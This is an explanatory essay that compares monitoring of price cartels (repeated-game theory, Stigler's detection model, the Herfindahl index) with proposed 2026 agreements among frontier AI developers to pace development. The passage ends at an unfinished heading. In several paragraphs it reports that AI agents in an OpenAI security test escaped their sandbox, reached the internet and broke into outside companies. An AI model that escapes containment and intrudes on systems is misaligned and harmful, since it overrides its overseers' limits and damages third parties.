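# Cartel and oligopoly monitoring as a precedent for policing agreements among AI developers

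## Agreements proposed among AI developers, and why they are compared with cartels

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree on prices, output, customers or another matter on which they would otherwise compete. Cement makers may agree on a price per ton, for example, and oil-exporting states may agree to pump less. Each member benefits when everyone keeps the agreement, but gains even more by secretly breaking it while the others keep it. In 2026, several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems proposed agreements, among themselves or through governments, to slow development or carry it out under common safety standards. Participants in such an agreement would have the same incentive to cheat, a problem businesses have tried to manage since the nineteenth century, mostly in secret and with mixed success.

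In a hypothetical town, two quarries agree to sell gravel at a high price. If both keep the agreement, each earns 10 a month. If one secretly offers discounts, it wins most of the customers and earns 15, while the other earns 2. If both discount, each earns 5. A quarry therefore earns more this month by discounting, whether its rival keeps the agreement (15 instead of 10) or breaks it (5 instead of 2). If both consider only this month, both discount and earn 5, although both would prefer 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Quarries that expect to sell for years can try to protect the agreement by threatening to answer discounts with their own, but the threat deters only a rival that expects its discounts to be discovered.

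Economists call the quiet discount *cheating*. The term is not a moral criticism, since a quarry that cheats on a price cartel benefits its customers. *Monitoring* is how members, or someone acting for them, find out whether everyone is keeping the agreement. Cartels form most readily in an *oligopoly*, a market with so few sellers that each must consider how the others will react. *Antitrust law*, known outside the United States as competition law, forbids many agreements between competitors and treats price fixing most severely. American executives have gone to prison for it. A price cartel therefore has to monitor its members without leaving records for the authorities to find.

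A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. An *AI pact* is any agreement, binding or not, among such companies to limit, pace or safeguard their work.

### The proposals of 2026

On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors, with each generation perhaps building the next faster than people could follow. Anthropic's Claude models were by then writing more than 80% of the company's own code. No mechanism for a coordinated pause existed, and Anthropic's call did not bind any other company. Two weeks later the heads of Anthropic,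 OpenAI and Google DeepMind together called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI, as PYMNTS reported in *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its security tests had escaped their closed environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

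The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They did not ask any company to slow down. According to the experts whose views Nolan reported, a company that slows alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, a problem that cartel members also face. The developers therefore want a neutral, government-backed party that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, and they want this monitoring in place before they agree to slow down. Some lawmakers went further. In a letter of September 4, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

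Anthropic's chief executive offered a plan on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. By "pacing" he did not mean a halt to training. He meant that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. (To align a model is to make its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.) The plan has three parts, which differ a good deal in how firm they are:

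- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once and alone, and called on governments to require it of the others.
- Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This is only a proposal, and Amodei conceded that some forms of it are legally difficult and would need government support.
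- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and as far as anyone can verify compliance. This too is a proposal, and no company could carry it out.

Rivals responded quickly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported favourable responses from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, and *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reported one from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They agreed only loosely. Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or for the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted, according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body, either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation.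 A company gives up very little by favouring pacing in public, and none of these replies committed a company to a limit.

The nearest thing to a signed pact followed on September 29, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed the signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The text itself bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduced most of it. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

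1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that those controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
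4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, and said it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino pointed out that it creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. The White House adviser David Sacks took it as proof that they were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was "a start". Londono (2026) wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord was in many ways a positive step towards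 a standard of self-regulation but left open other questions about governing frontier AI.

The accord lacks two features of a cartel agreement. It sets no limit on how fast or how far any company may go, so it has no equivalent of an agreed price or output. The auditor also reports its findings to the company's own board rather than to the other signatories. If one company hired a lenient auditor or let the arrangement lapse, nothing in the four layers would alert its rivals.

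In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (his term for the outsiders with employee-like access), speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still held that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he described some further voluntary measures as first steps that the company hoped to formalise. The outline will bind other developers only if a legislature adopts it.

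A limit on pace could take the form of a cartel's *quota*, the maximum output that an agreement allows a member. Developers would agree on a ceiling for the capability of their models, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding it. The developers would also need a measure of capability that they all accept.

By early December, Anthropic had bound itself to admit evaluators, and six companies had made a moral commitment to audit themselves. No frontier developer had publicly promised another to train more slowly, but whether they had in effect agreed to do so is in dispute. Subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

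### The "AI OPEC"

Critics brought the word "cartel" into the debate as an accusation. The day after Amodei's September essay, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, described the big developers as "a cartel by any other name" that wanted to dictate terms to everyone else under the protection of an antitrust waiver. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said they wanted "cartel-like policy" to shield their models from competition, including from open-source models, which anyone may alter and run on their own hardware. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust authorities, objected to pairing new regulation, which would keep newcomers out, with an exemption that would free the incumbents from antitrust rules. Information Age collected all three remarks within days of the essay. In October, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for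 an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Liz Hoffman, business editor of the news site Semafor, doubted that a cartel of AI developers would work, which these critics had taken for granted. She compared it with OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, whose member states agree on how much oil to produce. In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) began with a precedent from the first weeks of the pandemic, when the heads of competing car companies wanted to close their factories together and their lawyers stepped in. She also wrote that Zuckerberg wanted no part of such an arrangement, and that cutthroat competition seems to come naturally to technology executives. In a panel discussion on September 30, reported by Scott (2026) in *Oil Prices, OpenAI's IPO Delay, And The Case For An 'AI OPEC'*, she added that OPEC itself struggles to control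 its members' production and that AI models increasingly resemble a commodity. She argued that, given enough time and capital, the developers' models will converge, and the real value will lie in the applications and services built on them.

Zuckerberg's refusal to join the push for pacing is the most concrete of these reasons. He cited liability and competition, according to Constantin (2026) in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*. He signed the White House Accord twelve days after Hoffman's column, but the accord contains nothing that would slow Meta down. If a large developer stays outside an agreement that does limit pace, it can take the customers and the lead that the other developers give up.

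Commoditization would undermine a cartel formed for profit, because a few companies cannot raise a model's price for long by holding back if many others can make much the same one. It would complicate a safety pact by bringing more companies to the frontier, so more parties would have to join and be monitored. OPEC's trouble with its own members shows that overproduction is hard to stop even when output can be measured in barrels. It does not show that an agreement with some overproduction is worthless. A safety pact with occasional breaches might likewise be better than none, depending on how much harm the breaches caused.

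### How far the likeness goes

The resemblance to cartels is strongest in the structure of the industry. The White House treated just five developers and one chipmaker as the industry's leadership, and each of the five plainly watches the other four. As with most cartels, some producers are outside the group. Axios reported that American developers and officials feared a slowdown at home would give the lead to China, whose open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were closing the gap.

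AI developers also stand to gain from cheating. Signers of the July statement wrote of "intense competitive pressure", and in September both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at likely valuations above a trillion dollars each. The gain may also be harder to reverse than in an ordinary cartel. A quarry that discounts for a month wins a month's extra profit, but if AI speeds up AI research as much as Anthropic fears, a developer that cheats for a few months could gain a lead that its rivals cannot take back by cheating too.

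Developers' conduct is also hard to see from outside. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face break-in was a research system more capable than anything the company had released, and OpenAI said it was never meant for release. Outsiders learned of that model's part in the break-in because OpenAI disclosed it. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. A quarry's managers know when they give a discount, but a developer can break a safety commitment through the behaviour of its models and be slow to find out. Those who monitor an AI pact would therefore have to look for accidents as well as deceit.

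A price cartel exists to raise profits, while the proposed AI pacts exist, their proponents say, to prevent disasters. Critics reply that this stated aim is convenient for the developers. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, and Kevin Kelly, an investment executive on Hoffman's panel, thought that OpenAI's real concern was competition from open-source models and the enormous cost of staying in business. Motives are hard to prove, and a pact could both reduce danger and protect incumbents. Its terms are a better guide, because a rule that a model must pass certain tests before release has an obvious connection with safety, while a rule about what to charge for the model has none.

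A more important difference for monitoring is that a price cartel harms its customers when members keep the agreement, whereas an AI pact that works as intended protects outsiders, and cheating endangers them. Much of the damage from a model that escapes control or helps an attacker would fall on people who have no stake in the company. This weakens the members' own motive to keep the agreement, because a developer that wrecks a safety pact passes much of the loss to others, while a quarry that wrecks its cartel loses its share of the cartel's profits. But outsiders have a reason to report dangerous conduct by an AI developer, whereas customers have no reason to tell a cartel that one of its members is selling too cheaply. Hugging Face, for example, went to the police about what OpenAI's agents had done.

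Finally, a price cartel must be kept secret unless a government runs or protects it, as with OPEC. An AI pact can publish its terms, name its auditors and invite employees to report breaches, provided that antitrust law permits the agreement. The White House Accord, for example, was published on the president's social media account with a page of signatures. But publishing an agreement does not reveal what happens inside the companies' data centres, so the developers face the same problem there as the quarries.

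## Why the speed of detection decides whether cheating pays

A quarry that gives secret discounts earns extra profit until its rival finds out, and the longer that takes, the less a later price war can offset the gain. Cheating pays if the profit now outweighs the losses later, and economists use a repeated game to compare the two.

### The repeated game

The standard theory goes back to *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman 1971). A supergame is the same game played repeatedly with no fixed end. In the theory, every firm keeps the agreement as long as all the others have kept it, and after any cheating they all return to competing permanently. The threat of permanent competition can hold an agreement together without a contract or a court if the firms care enough about the future.

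The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a firm gives to profit one period later compared with profit now. A firm with a monthly δ of 0.99 values a dollar next month at 99 cents and a dollar next year at about 89 cents. Most early work on endlessly repeated games left discounting out, though Fudenberg and Maskin name Friedman as an exception. Without discounting, the speed of detection would hardly matter, because a permanent punishment would deter a firm however late it began.

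Suppose n equal firms each earn a profit of π a month under the agreement, and one of them secretly undercuts the rest. In the harshest version of the game, it captures the whole market and earns the industry's entire profit, nπ a month, for k months. Then the others respond, and competition drives every firm's profit to zero.

1. A firm that keeps the agreement earns π + δπ + δ²π + …, which adds up to π/(1 − δ).
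2. A firm that cheats earns nπ(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹), which adds up to nπ(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ), and nothing afterwards.
3. Cheating does not pay when π/(1 − δ) ≥ nπ(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ).
4. Dividing both sides by π/(1 − δ) leaves 1 ≥ n(1 − δᵏ).
5. Rearranging gives **δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n**.

The left side is the weight a firm gives today to profit in the month when the punishment begins. With four firms, this weight must be at least three quarters for the agreement to survive. If δ is 0.99 a month, the agreement survives even if cheating goes unnoticed for 28 months. If δ is 0.95, the limit is 5 months.

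Like impatience, the risk that the contest will end makes future profits count for less. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that it ends for good, perhaps because a new product makes the old one worthless. The weight the patient firm puts on next month's profit then falls from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, and the longest tolerable delay drops from 28 months to between 4 and 5.

Longest delay, in whole months, at which cheating does not pay:

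| Number of equal firms | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99, with a 5% monthly chance that the contest ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 13 | 11 |
| 4 | 28 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

Larger groups do worse because each member has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by cheating. This result is arithmetic, not evidence about real cartels. The delay k also includes the time rivals need to respond once they know about the cheating. For an AI developer, responding might mean restarting a large training programme.

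A cheater rarely captures the whole market overnight, and firms usually still earn some profit during a price war. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005) gives a more general condition under which cheating does not pay, δᵏ ≥ T/(T + D), where k is the number of months the cheating goes unnoticed. T, the temptation, is the extra profit from a month of cheating, and D, the deterrent, is the monthly profit a firm loses once cooperation collapses. For the two quarries, T is 15 − 10 and D is 10 − 5, so the threshold is one half. With a δ of 0.99, a secret discount would have to go unnoticed for more than five and a half years before it paid.

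Uncertain detection can also deter cheating. If each month of cheating has a fixed chance of being detected, Overgaard and Møllgaard's version of the condition implies that four firms with a δ of 0.99 need a chance of only about 3% a month. With the 5% risk that the contest ends, they need about 19%. All of this assumes that firms never mistake bad luck for cheating.

### A large prize today

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) drops the assumption that every month is alike and lets demand rise and fall. Firms see how strong demand is before they set their prices, and they discover any cheating at the end of the month. With n firms, a cheater gains n − 1 times what it would have earned that month by cooperating. The punishment costs it the profits of future months, when demand will on average be ordinary. A boom therefore raises the gain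 from cheating but not the penalty, so firms are most tempted to cheat when demand is strongest.

In the four-firm example with a 5% chance of ending, a firm loses about 16 ordinary months' profit if the agreement collapses. A firm that cheats for one month gains three times that month's profit, so cheating pays when the month is more than about five times as profitable as usual. A cartel that expects such a boom can agree on a lower price while it lasts, to reduce the gain from cheating. An AI pact could similarly require less restraint when the potential commercial gains are largest, though that may also be when restraint is most needed.

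The evidence for the theory is suggestive. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), the working paper behind the article, found that American cement prices tended to fall relative to other prices when the economy grew faster. It also cited research by Timothy Bresnahan in which car makers' prices looked competitive in the boom year of 1955 and collusive in the years before and after.

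Their third case is the railroad cartel between Chicago and New York in the 1880s. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years of heaviest rail shipments. But low rates attract freight, so the price wars may have caused some of the traffic. The number of days that ice kept competing ships off the Great Lakes is a cleaner measure of demand for the railroads, but it fits the pattern less well. Ice closed the lake route for 58 days in both the 1883 and 1884 seasons, yet the cartel held in 1883.

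### The last round

If everyone knows which month is the last, everyone cheats in that month because nobody can punish them afterward. Since they will all cheat in the last month anyway, the threat of punishment doesn't deter cheating in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. A known end date can therefore undo an agreement from its first day, whereas an uncertain one only lowers the discount factor.

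If AI-driven research turned a few months of cheating into a lasting lead, an AI developer could be in something like a last round, even with no known end date. The think tank IFP, in a report on the July employee statement, concluded that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support. That does not establish that a short head start would last. But a developer that believed it would last would have little reason to fear punishment, because it would expect to stay ahead even if its rivals went back to racing.

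To include this in the repeated game, suppose that the cheater, once found out, earns cπ a month permanently instead of nothing. The condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − c). For four firms with a δ of 0.99, keeping half of what the agreement paid (c = 0.5) cuts the tolerable delay from 28 months to 15. If the cheater keeps all of it (c = 1), the right side equals 1 and no delay is short enough to deter cheating.

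In an AI race, c would probably grow with k, since a longer secret run produces a bigger lead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of that maximum. Under pacing, both firms develop only as fast as safety knowledge advances. Each firm's internal progress stays hidden for a time L, until it deploys its model. A firm that secretly runs at full speed gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and if both race from then on, the lead is permanent. With g at one half, six hidden months produce a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Evaluators inside the companies would shorten L by reporting progress before deployment.

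The same reasoning appears in work on agreements between states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements resting on verification are less fragile than they may look. A member can abandon one suddenly, but the other side can leave just as quickly once it detects the breach, so the defector has little time to build a lead.

A detection delay that is short enough to deter cheating when a pact begins may later become too long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that pause AI development while their stock of chips keeps growing. In the main example, the weaker country is six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it started on the first day of the pause. If it started two years later, it would need less than six months, because it would have far more computing power. The agreement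 stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or after about 11 if the countries also need two months to restart their own programmes after an alarm.

Leading AI companies are closer to equals, which makes cheating harder to deter. A company level with its rivals moves ahead as soon as it cheats, so monitoring can deter it only if a small lead is not yet decisive. Gan's agreement between two equal countries lasts about a year if a decisive advantage requires a lead of 12 months' full-speed progress, but it cannot start if 6 months' progress is enough. The payoffs and monitoring costs behind these results are invented for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact timing.

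Gan also finds that monitoring can deter cheating even if it misses most cheaters. In the example, a country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating undetected and 1.0 from cheating and being caught, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. A price cartel could tolerate those odds, but they look poor for an AI pact meant to prevent a disaster. A pact that had to stop most attempts as well as discourage them would need much more monitoring.

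### What a developer has to lose

Developers also have reasons to want a pact kept. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Hassabis was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

One such reason is that cheating could cause an accident that destroys the cheater's own business. In the repeated game, this risk has the same effect as detection, since both end the cheater's profit. For four firms with a δ of 0.99, an added accident risk of about 3% for each month of cheating is enough to make cheating unprofitable, even if nobody ever finds out.

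The 5% chance that the contest ends had the opposite effect, because it applied whether or not anyone cheated and so left honest firms with less future to protect. A developer holds back because of the risk that its own cheating adds. If it thinks that a catastrophe is likely whatever it does, the danger may even push it to race. Wioletta Dziuda argued in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market race even when they expect reaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) to leave them worse off.

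A lasting lead can also outweigh the fear of an accident. A firm that expected to quadruple its profit permanently would accept almost a three-in-four chance of ruin if it counted ruin only as lost profit. The people who run AI companies presumably consider ruin worse than that, which would make restraint easier to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh use three rates to work out how far self-interest goes. α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β is the rate at which that profit shrinks with its rival's capability, and λ is the constant rate at which disaster strikes while the most capable model is ahead of safety.

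- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, however fast they detect cheating.
- If λ is at least (1 − g)α, they can sustain it however slow detection is, because racing is too dangerous for the racer itself.
- In between, pacing holds only if hidden progress comes to light within a critical time.

The middle range is the only one where monitoring determines whether pacing can hold, and it widens the more a rival's progress hurts a firm. Even where pacing can hold, racing is also an equilibrium, so firms that expect each other to race will race.

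Self-interest also leaves out most of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in which a catastrophe at any one ruins all three, but each counts only its own loss. Competition for the market raises the risk even more than this neglect of others' losses. When full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the competition closes more than nine tenths of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. That share depends on which of the two causes is removed first, and averages 65% over both orders. This weakens the case for a pact that relies on fear of accidents, because such a pact leaves the commercial prize in place.

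Developers that are willing to slow down together still need to know that the others have done so. In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms decides when to stop developing permanently, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is too long, a firm that stops first falls behind and stays exposed to the risk from its rival's work, so both may race forever although each would prefer that both stopped. In one numerical example, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 periods. Shortening the delay helps, but it also gives a firm more reason to keep developing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. When firms are moderately unsure whether a rival would ever stop, faster monitoring can therefore break up a plan to stop together, and it has to become much faster before either firm is willing to stop first.

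## Inferring secret cheating from lost customers: Stigler's theory

The repeated game takes as given the number of months that cheating stays hidden. Seven years before Friedman's paper, the Chicago economist George Stigler had asked in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) what determines that number. Earlier theories of oligopoly usually began with a guess about how each firm expects its rivals to react. Stigler instead assumed that the firms wish to collude and asked whether they can police the agreement. He treated this as a problem of information, because a firm whose sales fall has to work out whether the cause is a rival's cheating or bad luck.

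Direct evidence of a secret discount is hard to get. A seller accused of discounting will deny it or blame a disobedient subordinate, and it can disguise the discount as better terms on something other than price. Buyers are unreliable sources. They may reveal a discount to get other sellers to match it, but they learn to keep quiet if each disclosure ends the discount, and they often invent offers to test the sellers. Even inspecting cartel members' accounts gives only limited assurance. But a secret discount benefits the cheater only if it attracts business, so a successful cheater must be getting customers it would not otherwise have. Stigler therefore defined perfect collusion as a state in which no buyer voluntarily changes sellers.

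### Where the missing customers show up

Some customers change sellers for reasons unrelated to price. Suppose that, when nobody cheats, each of a firm's N regular customers returns with probability p, independently of the others. The firm then expects Np of them to return. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically varies from Np by chance, is √(Np(1 − p)).

If p is 0.8, a firm with 100 customers expects 80 to return, with a standard deviation of 4. If a rival's secret discounts lure away 5 of the 80, the firm is left with 75. A result that bad would happen by chance about one time in eight, so it is weak evidence of cheating. A firm with 10,000 customers expects 8,000 to return, with a standard deviation of 40. If it loses the same proportion to a rival, it is short 500 customers, or more than twelve standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance.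 Cheating is therefore much easier to detect when there are many small buyers than when there are a few large ones.

A cheater can find extra business in three places, and each produces a different signal, an observation related to cheating that does not prove it:

- **Rivals' regular customers.** The victim sees too few of its own customers return. In Stigler's test, a firm suspects a particular rival if its own losses are one standard deviation above normal and that rival's gains from them are also one standard deviation above normal.
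- **The cheater's own regular customers.** Some would normally have drifted away, but the discount keeps them. No single rival can tell whether it is receiving its fair share of another firm's departing customers, so the rivals have to pool their figures. Stigler thought this evidence would seldom help, because a cheater's gains from its rivals usually give it away sooner.
- **New customers.** Without cheating, each of ten equal sellers expects a tenth of them. Here too the rivals have to pool their figures. With 100 regular customers in the market and ten new ones a year, a cheater could raise its sales by about 17% through new customers before the pooled figures looked suspicious.

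Watching for longer helps a firm tell cheating from bad luck. If the firm with 100 customers loses an extra 5 every month, it has lost an extra 30 after six months. The standard deviation over the same period is only about 10, because good and bad months partly cancel out. Carlton and Peltzman (2010) noted in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* that a false accusation may start a costly price war, which is a reason to wait. But the cheater profits throughout those six months, which are the detection delay in the repeated game. Stigler expected repetition to help much only where buyers purchase often.

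### Which markets hide a cheater

Stigler predicted that cartels would hold their prices better against small buyers than against large ones. Apart from the statistical reason, a cheater would rather win over a few big customers because rivals may hear about discounts through gossip. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of 100, and it will almost certainly hear about at least one of 1,000.

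More sellers also make cheating more attractive, because a cheater can take business from more rivals while the amount it can safely take from each changes little. Stigler's formula gives the following limits when 90% of customers normally return and the rivals do not pool their figures.

Largest total gain in sales before any one rival has grounds for suspicion:

| Number of sellers | 100 buyers in the whole market | 10 buyers per seller |
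|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 9% |
| 5 | 23% | 34% |
| 10 | 49% | 49% |
| 20 | 105% | 69% |

The middle column exaggerates the effect, because adding sellers to a market of 100 buyers also leaves each seller with fewer customers. With 10 buyers per seller, the limit rises more slowly.

Firms can lower these limits by pooling information. In the market with ten sellers and 100 buyers, nine firms that combine their figures can hold the tenth to a gain of just under 29%, instead of 49%. A merger of the nine would have the same effect. Stigler warned that pooling becomes expensive as the number of firms grows, and that a firm supplying figures may itself be the cheater.

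High turnover among customers makes monitoring harder. Stigler's extreme case was construction, where a client builds a plant only once, so no seller can say that a rival stole a regular customer. He expected collusion there to be severely limited unless the bidding was open.

A cartel doesn't have to infer cheating from lost customers if its members fix their market shares, inspect one another's output, and make those that sell too much compensate those that sell too little. Secret discounts then bring a member no extra profit. Stigler considered this the ideal method where output is easy to inspect, and noted that legal cartels used it widely. It is risky for illegal cartels because the payments and output records are evidence of collusion.

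In the other arrangement, the buyer reveals the prices. When a government takes sealed bids and opens them in public, every bidder learns who offered what, and nobody can secretly undercut the agreed price without bribing an official. Stigler therefore predicted that collusion would work best against buyers who report their prices fully and truthfully. Governments do not always pay cartel prices, he argued, partly because they usually buy too little of any one product to make collusion worth the trouble.

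Carlton and Peltzman concluded that private buyers may do better by keeping the prices they pay secret. After deregulation allowed American truckers and railroads to depart from published tariffs, most freight moved at confidential, individually negotiated rates.

### The Herfindahl index

Stigler also used the model to choose a measure of concentration, meaning how far a few firms dominate a market. Suppose m new customers arrive and a firm with market share s wins each with probability s.

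1. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the number of customers it wins is ms(1 − s).
2. Adding this up over all the firms gives m(Σs − Σs²).
3. The shares add up to 1, so the total is **m(1 − H)**, where H = Σs².

H is the Herfindahl index, which Orris Herfindahl proposed in a 1950 dissertation on the steel industry. When H is higher, there is less random variation to conceal cheating. Four equal firms have an H of 0.25. If one firm has 70% of the market and three have 10% each, H is 0.52 and the total variance is about a third lower. The conventional measure at the time, the combined share of the four largest firms, is 100% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

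Stigler also derived the same index as an approximation for regular customers. He called the similarity between the two results superficial, because only the result for new customers assumes that firms pool their information. He did not show that prices follow H more closely than they follow the simpler measure. The US Department of Justice nevertheless adopted H in its 1982 merger guidelines. Carlton and Peltzman suspect it did so because William Baxter, who then ran its Antitrust Division, admired Stigler's work.

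### How well the evidence supports the theory

Stigler called his tests "fragments of evidence". In 53 American cities in 1939, newspaper advertising rates, adjusted for circulation, were about 5% above average where there was one evening paper and 5% below average where there were two. Among 345 AM radio stations in four Midwestern states in 1961, rates were only about 5% lower when a county had twice as many stations, and this difference was not clearly distinguishable from zero. Across 17 industries, profits tended to rise with concentration, but only when the Herfindahl index (H) was above about 0.25 or the four largest firms had more than about 80% of output.

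As Carlton and Peltzman objected, none of this tests what was new in the theory. Economists already believed that concentration raises prices. Stigler added that prices depend on how easily firms can detect a discount.

Stigler's figures for eight steel products in 1939 come closer. Average discounts from the list price ranged from 0.9% to 8.8% and were largest for the products whose prices varied most between buyers. He took this as a sign that discounts spread where sellers know little about each other's prices, but giving discounts to only some buyers would produce the same pattern under almost any theory. He also wrote that the more concentrated products had larger discounts, which would count against his theory, but his table shows the reverse, with a rank correlation of about −0.55. According to the survey that supplied the prices, very large buyers got bigger discounts than small ones.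 One very large buyer refused to reveal what it paid, for fear of breaking confidence with the steel mills.

Stigler judged the evidence "fairly favorable" but not strong. Laboratory experiments later tested the role of information more directly. *Conspiracies and Secret Discounts in Laboratory Markets* (Davis and Holt, 1998) let sellers conspire to fix prices. When every price was public, the sellers almost always reached and kept near-monopoly prices. When they could also give secret discounts, agreements were much harder to sustain and prices tended to fall towards competitive levels. Prices fell less consistently if the sellers learned afterwards how much had been sold, which fits Stigler's view that sales figures can partly replace knowledge of prices. A field experiment, *Conspiracies and secret price discounts in the marketplace* (2005), found prices between the collusive and competitive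 levels when sellers had only imperfect signals of each other's prices. Experienced buyers pushed prices down further.

The main criticism of Stigler is that he explains detection in detail but barely explains punishment. He wrote that rivals will match a discount once they discover it, which defeats its purpose. But matching does not take back what the cheater has already earned, and Stigler did not say how long low prices should last or how the cartel would recover. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, later supplied a full equilibrium, in which each firm's conduct is its best response to everyone else's. The form of punishment can also determine whether collusion lasts. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, modelled Stigler's setting of secret prices and visible sales. They found that price wars that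 hurt all members alike could not sustain collusion, but payments from members that sold too much to those that sold too little could.

By Stigler's estimate, an innocent rival would fail the test about one time in ten, and he did not work out how much these false alarms would hurt the cartel. Customer movements also reveal only differences between sellers. If all the members secretly give the same discount, no customer has a reason to move and nobody sees anything unusual.

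### Market share as evidence about AI developers

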